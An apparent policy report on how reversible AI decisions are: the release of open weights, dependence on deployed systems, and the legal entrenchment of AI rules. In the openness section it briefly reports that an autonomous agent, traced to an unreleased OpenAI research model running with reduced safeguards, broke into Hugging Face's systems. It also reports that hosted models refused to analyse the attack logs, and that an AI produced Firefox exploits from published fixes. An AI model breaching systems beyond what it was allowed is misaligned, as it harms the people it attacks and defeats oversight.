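In every year, release adds more to defenders than to the other group, and what it adds to each shrinks as substitutes spread. Opportunists are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go looking for one. If they have no substitute, release gives them the full amount, 1, and this doesn't shrink over time.

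Harm and benefit depend on how each group uses the capability. Suppose defenders prevent as much harm with each unit of capability as skilled attackers cause with theirs, and opportunists cause a twentieth as much. After one year, release prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.44 (0.39 from skilled attackers and 0.05 from opportunists), a net benefit of 0.06. Commey then subtracts a term for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. If that term exceeds 0.06, release is the worse choice, even though defenders gained more capability than skilled attackers did.

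The same happens in Commey's full comparison of four policies. With his default settings, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later scores best (−1.07), followed by immediate publication with safeguards (−1.11), permanent restriction (−1.46), and publication with minimal safeguards (−1.96). Commey sets the irreversible loss from publishing with safeguards at 0.38. If it were above about 0.73, permanent restriction would beat immediate publication with safeguards. Giving defenders the model first would still rank highest, because it postpones the irreversible loss and Commey discounts later losses. Permanent restriction would rank first only if the loss were roughly three times the default.

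Nobody has measured any of these values. Commey describes the rates as illustrative and says the time attackers need to find a substitute is one of the quantities still unknown. He tried 2,048 combinations of settings, and immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them and permanent restriction in 18%. The share for restriction ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely he let the settings vary. These percentages depend on the settings he chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

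The assumption that groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful, because when Z.ai publishes a model, attackers, defenders and opportunists all get it on the same day. If an equivalent open model is only months away, opportunists will soon have a substitute too, and withholding one model makes little lasting difference to any of these groups. The open-closed gap therefore matters more in practice than the difference between 0.95 and 0.70.

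The model is most useful for judging a head start for defenders. With the default settings, selected defenders have about a 60% chance of installing protection within a six-month head start and before skilled attackers find a substitute. Even an unlimited head start raises this only to 72%, because some attackers will still be faster. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time. A developer that promises a head start should be able to say how quickly its chosen defenders can install their fixes.

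### Harms that fade and harms that last

Cyberattacks rely on flaws that software companies can fix, and an attack stops working against customers who have installed the fix. A released model may keep finding flaws in newer software, but defenders can search the same software with a newer model. The danger from an old model should therefore fade if defenders keep up.

Repair takes time, however, and it can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 work out from these published fixes what flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Someone who merely loaded a malicious page could have had their passwords stolen. A browser that updates itself every few weeks is vulnerable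 only briefly, but a hospital scanner that nobody updates stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

Biological knowledge may stay dangerous for much longer. A method for making a pathogen keeps working as long as people are susceptible to the disease. Vaccination is the closest equivalent to a software patch, but it is slower because researchers must develop the vaccine, factories must produce it and people must agree to take it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and users can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards.

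Defences can still make such knowledge less useful. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. These measures take years, and governments must keep paying for them between outbreaks. The risk also depends on how much a model adds to what textbooks and papers already offer, which researchers have begun to test in laboratory trials.

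The harm from sexual deepfakes persists for a different reason. An old image generator can still produce a fake convincing enough to humiliate someone, and better generators don't protect the victim. The marginal risk from any one generator falls because others are just as easy to get, but the total harm stays the same or rises.

### The case for and against openness

Keeping weights private can leave defenders without help when they need it, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. After an autonomous agent broke into its systems, its staff asked hosted commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because their safeguards classified the attacker's commands as an attempted attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on their own machines, which also kept the evidence from outside companies. Keeping weights private also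 did not prevent the attack, since OpenAI later traced it mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

Open models also have benefits outside emergencies. AISI notes that they let users keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Its own safety researchers need model weights for some of their work. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise in training AI, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it.

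Much of the benefit to defenders doesn't require publishing the weights, though. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that hosts could offer identified emergency teams a mode with fewer restrictions. Either might have worked for Hugging Face without giving criminals the same tool. But these arrangements favour organisations that a company or government has already approved, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not be among them.

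Opponents of openness also doubt that defenders can use open models quickly enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. His argument is most persuasive where a single successful attack could kill many people, since defenders would then have to stop every attempt.

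Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer might first offer a monitored service, then let customers retrain the model on the developer's computers, then give vetted defenders more access, and publish the weights only if society seems ready. Until then, the developer can still choose whether to publish, and defences have time to improve. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in open models, but its approach gives it a reason to withhold some of them.

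The approach works only if a bad result can stop the next stage. Moonshot had announced the date for Kimi K3's weights before the official test came out, and four days would have been too short for anyone to act on a worse result. A short hosted stage is probably enough for cyber abilities that open models already have. Waiting is worth much more for biological abilities that no open model has yet, because publishing the weights could add a danger that will not fade.

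### Where export controls still work

In January 2025, the United States introduced export controls on model weights. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), they covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations but exempted any whose weights were already published. A developer could therefore avoid the controls by publishing its weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the wider rule that included them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the department is not enforcing the controls on weights.

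Controls have much more effect on hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, a secret letter had in effect removed a technology from the whole world. The day after the order, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and no American order could have withdrawn it.

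Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For large models, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* identifies the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them as possible chokepoints. Commey notes that limits on chip exports may slow the training of the next model but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

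The Chinese government can act earlier, before a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. On 16 October, Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft therefore would not recall existing copies, but a licensing requirement could still stop a dangerous model before its first download if officials test the model and are willing to refuse a licence. If approval becomes a formality, the draft will change little, and foreign governments that want to prevent a Chinese release will have to persuade Beijing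 to block it.

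## How dependence makes deployed AI hard to withdraw

A company that keeps its model's weights private can switch the model off in a minute. But it may be unable to do so in practice, because hospitals, businesses and government offices can come to rely on the model so heavily that losing it would hurt them more than its faults do.

### How dependence builds up

Dependence often begins when an organisation rearranges its work around a system. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can book more patients with the same number of radiologists. Withdrawing the AI would then mean cancelling appointments or finding more radiologists. Meanwhile, experienced staff retire, and new staff get little practice at reading scans unaided.

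Organisations also tailor their software to one supplier. Palantir supplies the US military with Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Reuters reported in Air Force Times (2026) that Maven relied on instructions and automated workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code. To remove Claude, Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the platform.

Users also adapt to a model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worries about the period just after a switch. People who have spent months with one model know which of its answers need a second look, and they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new model's.

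Suppliers have reason to encourage this dependence. Anthropic and several competitors offered their models to US agencies for $1 a year each, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. That price makes it easy to start using a model but doesn't make it any easier to stop. If one supplier wins nearly all the customers, its rivals may leave the market, and customers then have no other supplier to switch to. People can also grow fond of a chatbot, and laws and interest groups may come to protect established systems.

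### Why users keep a system that does harm

A user who has to pay a one-off cost S to leave a harmful system will do so only if

T × (sH − B) > S

T is the number of years the user looks ahead, and H is the harm the system does each year. The user bears only a share, s, of that harm. B is how much more the system is worth to the user each year than the best alternative, ignoring the harm.

Suppose an AI system is worth $2 million a year more to a group of hospitals than its old method but does $5 million of harm a year. The hospitals bear half of the harm and their patients bear the rest. If the hospitals look five years ahead, they would gain 5 × ($2.5 million − $2 million), or $2.5 million, by dropping the system, before counting the cost of doing so. That cost starts at $1 million and rises by $1 million for every year of use, as staff move on and software accumulates. The hospitals would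 therefore drop the system if they discovered the harm after one year, when doing so costs $2 million, but keep it if they discovered the harm after two years, when the cost is $3 million.

For hospitals and patients together, withdrawing the system is worth 5 × (5 − 2), or $15 million, so it remains worthwhile for about 14 years. For most of that time, the system stays in use only because the hospitals don't bear the full harm. A regulator could get them to withdraw it by ordering them to, making them compensate patients in full, or paying part of the switching cost. After 14 years, even a regulator who counted everyone's losses would keep the system, unless someone found a cheaper way to switch.

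The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't know enough about its effects to see why it should. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that change is slow and expensive. The dilemma is worst for harms that appear only through use, because that use also makes the technology harder to give up.

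Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. In the hospital example, that means keeping S low. The dilemma is only a tendency, because the cost of leaving doesn't have to rise by $1 million a year. How fast it rises depends partly on whether people keep the skills to work without the system.

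### Whether people lose the old skills

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after.

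Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, working without its help, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the link with AI remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. A six-point fall would mean that in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors working unaided missed adenomas they would previously have found.

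The study was observational, and every centre introduced the software, so it had no comparison group of doctors working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that changes in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than adenomas but less well tested as a measure of quality.

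| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients at the time, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may come from a habit of relying on the software, which fades once the software is gone. But the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

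The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other colonoscopy research is mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over the three years after AI was introduced, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result. However, ordinary practice during that time could have offset a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who learned without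 it, but the study covered only six doctors.

Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at controlling the plane by hand and reading instruments were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

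None of this comes close to the centuries-long recovery in *The enrichment paradox*, whose model starts from a society that has already lost nearly all of a skill. People who once learned a skill seem to keep much of it. People who never learn it are a greater worry, because there may be nobody to teach them once the last experienced doctors retire, but there is less evidence about them.

### The return of GPT-4o

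On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had treated it as a friend or partner and said they were grieving. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

OpenAI had replaced the model for commercial and technical reasons, so the episode doesn't show whether the company would have reversed a withdrawal made for safety. But later that month, the parents of the 16-year-old in California filed their lawsuit, which concerns GPT-4o, and the model stayed available to subscribers for more than five months afterwards. Resistance was much stronger in August, when users lost the whole model, than in April, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and users got back a version they already knew.

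OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though with hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Time, notice and newer models had greatly reduced the number of people who depended on GPT-4o.

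### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US export order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, is a better test of how fast a provider can act than of dependence. The order came at 5:21 pm Eastern time, three days after Fable 5's public release (Mishcon de Reya, 2026). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The company restored access on 1 July, after what Bove called a fragile truce with the administration (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

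The research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because few customers had had time to build anything around Fable 5. One user, Xiong, was running tasks on Fable 5 that weekend when he got a prompt to change models, but he was only testing it and had no deadline. If the order had come a year after launch, it would have affected products and staff that had adapted to the model, and customers would have had no more notice than they did in June.

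### The US government's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months because military platforms already relied on the technology.

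FedScoop and Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) describe quick exits at civilian agencies. The Pentagon took much longer.

| User | Replacement | Time to leave | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | None named | Almost at once | None; it was still trying the tool out |
| About 100 Treasury engineers | OpenAI and Google coding tools | About a week | None; a spokesman said the move went easily |
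| State Department's chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Under two weeks | Training data 13 months older |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Models from several companies | Over seven months | Rebuilt software and lost productivity; no published total |

The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude, partly because Claude had been the only model approved for classified work and every substitute needed security approval. In March the head of one contractor told Reuters that recertifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed on purpose because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

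The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026) reported that several people had told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Claude. It missed its deadline by several weeks but finished much sooner than the contractor's estimate implied.

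It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, but he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the gap doesn't only reflect the loss of Claude. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the accounts they cite of its struggle to remove Claude date from March. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the switch.

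The Pentagon was also seeking fewer restrictions on how it used AI, not trying to escape a harmful system, and it had the president's order behind it. An organisation that discovers a moderate harm in a useful product will rarely be under as much pressure to stop using it.

### Whether competition makes switching easy

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's head of technology, sees little difficulty in replacing a model. He claims that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models, and application developers choose among them. Palantir sells the software that connects these models, so it benefits if customers believe models are easy to replace, but the Treasury engineers' experience supports him.

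Competition can also return after one supplier has dominated. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that generals were suddenly calling small AI companies. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence companies in one investor's portfolio were replacing Claude in their defence work. So for text and code, where several companies sell models of similar quality, dependence on one supplier can mostly be reversed, though switching is costly.

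Changing supplier doesn't help if all the available models cause the same harm. If having any software mark the screen makes doctors less attentive, a rival's software will too. In the 2026 dispute, the Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, except for some tasks that went back to Excel. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop using AI for a task altogether.

Competition may make deployed AI even harder to withdraw. If one insurer halves the cost of handling claims with AI, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, and none can go back alone. A government could still require them all to stop, unless it had come to depend on the same systems. Dependence on this scale is part of the concern about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

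Withdrawing an AI system can also do irreversible harm, even when the dependence on it is temporary. If a hospital needs a year to retrain its staff after withdrawing a faulty diagnostic system, some patients may die of diseases that the system would have caught. A regulator should compare these deaths with the ones the system would cause if it stayed in use, and may do better to withdraw it in stages.

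### What keeps exit possible

Michael now calls it a mistake that the Pentagon relied on one model. A second supplier helps most if it has already passed security checks and handles some of the real work. The State Department's chatbot already drew on several models, and a source told FedScoop that this had proved the right approach. The backup also has to be independent of whatever might disable the main system. One government order could affect several American companies at once, so Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends considering suppliers in other regions and models that run on the customer's own machines, where outsiders can't control them.

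Customers also need data, instructions and test cases in a form that another model can use. Forrester advises them to list every workflow tied to a single model and to put a software layer between their workflows and the model, so that they can send requests elsewhere. Codekeeper, which sells services for protecting access to software, objects that such a layer is no use once the model is gone. This is true for abilities that only that model had, but the layer still helps when another company's model can do the job.

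Users will probably spend too little on these precautions. In the hospital example, suppose a second supplier costs $200,000 a year and lowers the cost of leaving after two years from $3 million to $2 million. If harm is discovered then, the hospitals gain $0.5 million by leaving. The second supplier has cost them $0.4 million by that point, so the spending is worthwhile for them only if the chance of harm is above 80%. Hospitals and patients together gain $13 million from leaving, so for them as a group the same spending is worthwhile if the chance is above about 3%. This is a good reason for regulators to require exit plans for systems that could harm outsiders. Codekeeper notes that auditors already expect firms under some EU rules to have tested plans for losing critical software.

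A manual fallback is the only one of these measures that works when every available model has the same fault. It needs enough people who still practise the old method to handle the most urgent work. A hospital could rehearse by performing one colonoscopy in twenty without AI, and comparing the results would reveal any loss of skill early. The Norwegian figures suggest that this would do patients little harm if their doctors were experienced, since experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it.

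Practicing without AI leads to more missed growths when doctors are less experienced, and these doctors need the practice most. They found larger growths in 39.5% of patients with AI and in 31.9% before they had it, so they could miss a growth in about eight of every 100 patients they examine unaided. A hospital could avoid most of these misses by having the doctor examine the bowel unaided first, then turn on the software for a second look. This takes longer, but the doctor gets the practice and the patient still benefits from the AI.

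## How AI policy choices become politically and legally entrenched

A legislature can repeal a bad AI law without tracking down any files or retraining any doctors, but the law may still stay in place for decades because the rules for changing it are demanding or because the people who gain from it fight to keep it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call these formal and functional entrenchment. In functional entrenchment, change is legally possible, but nobody can gather enough political support for it.

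### Legal barriers to change

AI rules written into a constitution are the hardest to reverse legally. Amending the US Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so an AI rule in it would outlast most changes of opinion. Treaties are usually easier to leave. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets a country withdraw about three months after giving notice.

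An ordinary American law cannot stop later legislatures from repealing it. Levinson and Sachs cite an 1879 Supreme Court ruling that let Ohio move a county seat even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it. By the same principle, Congress could not pass an AI law and forbid later Congresses to repeal it.

But if Congress overrides state AI laws (known as preemption), a state can't restore its own law, even if its voters want it back. Only Congress can lift the override, which usually takes a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. A budget bill needs only a simple majority of senators, so an override attached to one could be easier to pass than to repeal by ordinary legislation.

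Long contracts can make policy changes expensive. A government opposed to regulation could promise an AI company, in a 15-year contract, to cover the cost of any safety rule that later governments adopt. Those governments could still adopt the rule, but they would have to pay the company, because US courts normally make a government that breaks a contract pay damages rather than order it to perform. Most federal contracts are much less binding, since they let the government cancel at its convenience. The Pentagon was slow to stop using Claude more because of software and security approvals than because of contract law.

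### How a policy creates its own defenders

Pierson (2000) explains political entrenchment through path dependence, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. The standard illustration is an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw raises the expected final share of its colour from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth changes the current share by less than one percentage point. In policy, the added balls represent the organisations, skills and investments that people build around a rule.

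Pierson doubts that politics corrects its mistakes as well as markets do. People who buy a bad product can choose another, and the company soon loses money. Voters have one vote to cover hundreds of issues, and they can rarely tell which policy caused which result. Changing course hurts politicians immediately, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A legislature can therefore leave an AI rule in place even when it knows the rule has failed and has the power to fix it.

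Levinson and Sachs describe three ways a policy can become entrenched. One is by strengthening its supporters or weakening its opponents. Social Security, the US state pension, turned retired people into a powerful lobby that defends it. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republicans restricted public-sector unions, which mostly backed Democrats, and within two years the share of public employees with union representation fell from 53.4% to 37.6%. Light AI regulation could work like Social Security, by enriching companies and investors who then pay to keep it. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants one federal law to override state AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

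A policy can also change who takes part in politics. Congress admitted Nevada as a state in 1864, when it had only about 40,000 people, probably in part to add Republican senators. A strict AI law might become entrenched by driving its opponents elsewhere. In Colorado, however, the prospect of companies leaving worked against the law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* mentions widespread industry warnings that the state's AI Act would make technology companies avoid Colorado, and legislators replaced the Act before it took effect.

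Finally, politicians can move a decision to a body their opponents will find harder to influence, as presidents do when they appoint judges who serve for decades. Overriding state AI laws would move decisions from 50 legislatures to Congress. The EU made a smaller shift of this kind in July 2026, when it gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the AI Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

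The concept of entrenchment is easy to overapply. Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that the term now covers almost any process in which someone claims to find increasing returns. Social Security may last partly because people like it, and Levinson and Sachs themselves doubt that entrenchment has clear boundaries. A reasonable test is whether a policy would survive with only as much public support as it needed to pass.

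### Three commitments that did not last

By this test, recent AI rules have not been entrenched. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards they need before the duties begin. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

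Colorado went further and replaced its law. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session agreed only to postpone the law to June 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, but still requires companies to disclose and record how they use AI in important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

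In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic voluntarily committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The policy now has public but non-binding safety goals, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. It had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

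In all three cases, nobody had yet had to comply with the part that changed. The reversals are therefore little evidence of whether the original commitments would have worked. They were also easier because nobody had come to rely on the protection. A Colorado worker who had used the Act to overturn an automated rejection might have campaigned to keep it, but no worker had yet used it that way.

Some of Anthropic's policy became more durable when that policy and similar ones at other companies helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic can't repeal those laws the way it could withdraw its own promise to pause.

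### Choices that may last longer

Construction can entrench a policy without any change in the law. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that replaces a park's paved paths with gravel to keep bicycles out. A data center can similarly entrench a town's decision to host it, because the building stands for decades and the town may come to depend on its taxes.

Residents have much more power over a data center before construction starts. In November 2026, by Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states went against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-center capacity. A campaign to close a center that already employs people and pays local taxes would be harder to win.

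A law that shields companies from lawsuits could last because it weakens the people most likely to oppose it. Levinson and Sachs describe how Republicans in Texas and elsewhere limited jury awards, partly because lawyers who sue companies gave some of their earnings to Democrats. A shield for AI developers would leave fewer lawyers with the money or motive to campaign against it, and it would lead to fewer trials that reveal what companies knew. In 1996, Congress gave websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post. It narrowed the protection in 2018 but left most of it in place despite years of complaints from both parties.

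Repealing a liability shield may not help people already harmed. US courts presume that a new liability law doesn't apply to earlier conduct, so someone injured while the shield was in force might never recover damages. Colorado's replacement law includes a modest limit on liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* interprets the law as making developers liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

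### Attempts to override state AI laws

A federal override of state AI laws would do more damage to trial and error than any single bad state law. Other states can see how Colorado's law works before deciding whether to adopt it. An override would end successful and failed laws alike, so states could no longer compare their results.

The first attempt to block state AI laws, in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. Its supporters later cut this to five years and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants, according to Tech Policy Press. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen that the proposal would have blocked at least 200 state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state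 AI laws* (2025) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, which criticised a "patchwork" of state rules and cited Colorado's as an example (Ropes & Gray, 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws or withhold money, but it can't repeal those laws, and the next president can revoke it.

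In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill that would override state laws for a shorter period, three years. By December, Transformer reported that none of the three main AI bills before Congress would override stronger state laws.

Supporters of an override have a serious argument about cost. A small company may struggle to follow 50 different laws, and one large state can in effect set rules for the whole country if using one design everywhere is cheaper. A federal minimum standard that leaves states free to go further would answer only part of this complaint. But a state can correct its own mistake alone, whereas undoing a mistaken override would take another act of Congress.

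### Whether protective rules are easier to undo

Many critics of the AI industry believe that companies can dismantle protective rules more easily than the public can undo the companies' gains. The incentives support this view, because a rule may cost one company millions, which makes lobbying worthwhile, while each person it protects gains a little and may never know it. The Center for American Progress (2025) warns that overriding state laws could entrench the industry's power by leaving states unable to regulate it.

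Companies can also keep trying to block state AI laws. As the attempt to do so through the defense bill was failing, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said his party was still looking at other places for an override, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 41%. Supporters of strict rules can also try repeatedly, so persistence favours companies only if their victories last longer.

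The three retreats fit the critics' view, but the override votes don't, because two attempts backed by the White House and large companies failed within six months. The EU also added bans in the same law that delayed its high-risk duties. The industry is less united than the critics assume. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes AI money on both sides of the 2026 campaign. Gage puts spending by the pro-industry groups at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million by groups that favour more safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds.

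Most Republicans backed by the AI industry's groups lost in the midterm elections, including the South Carolina candidate on whom the groups had bet most heavily, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses are weak evidence of AI's influence on the vote, because Republicans lost all over the country. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Hashim, however, thinks AI decided few contests apart from certain local races and ballot measures. The poll result and Hashim's view are compatible, since voters may care about an issue without changing which party they choose.

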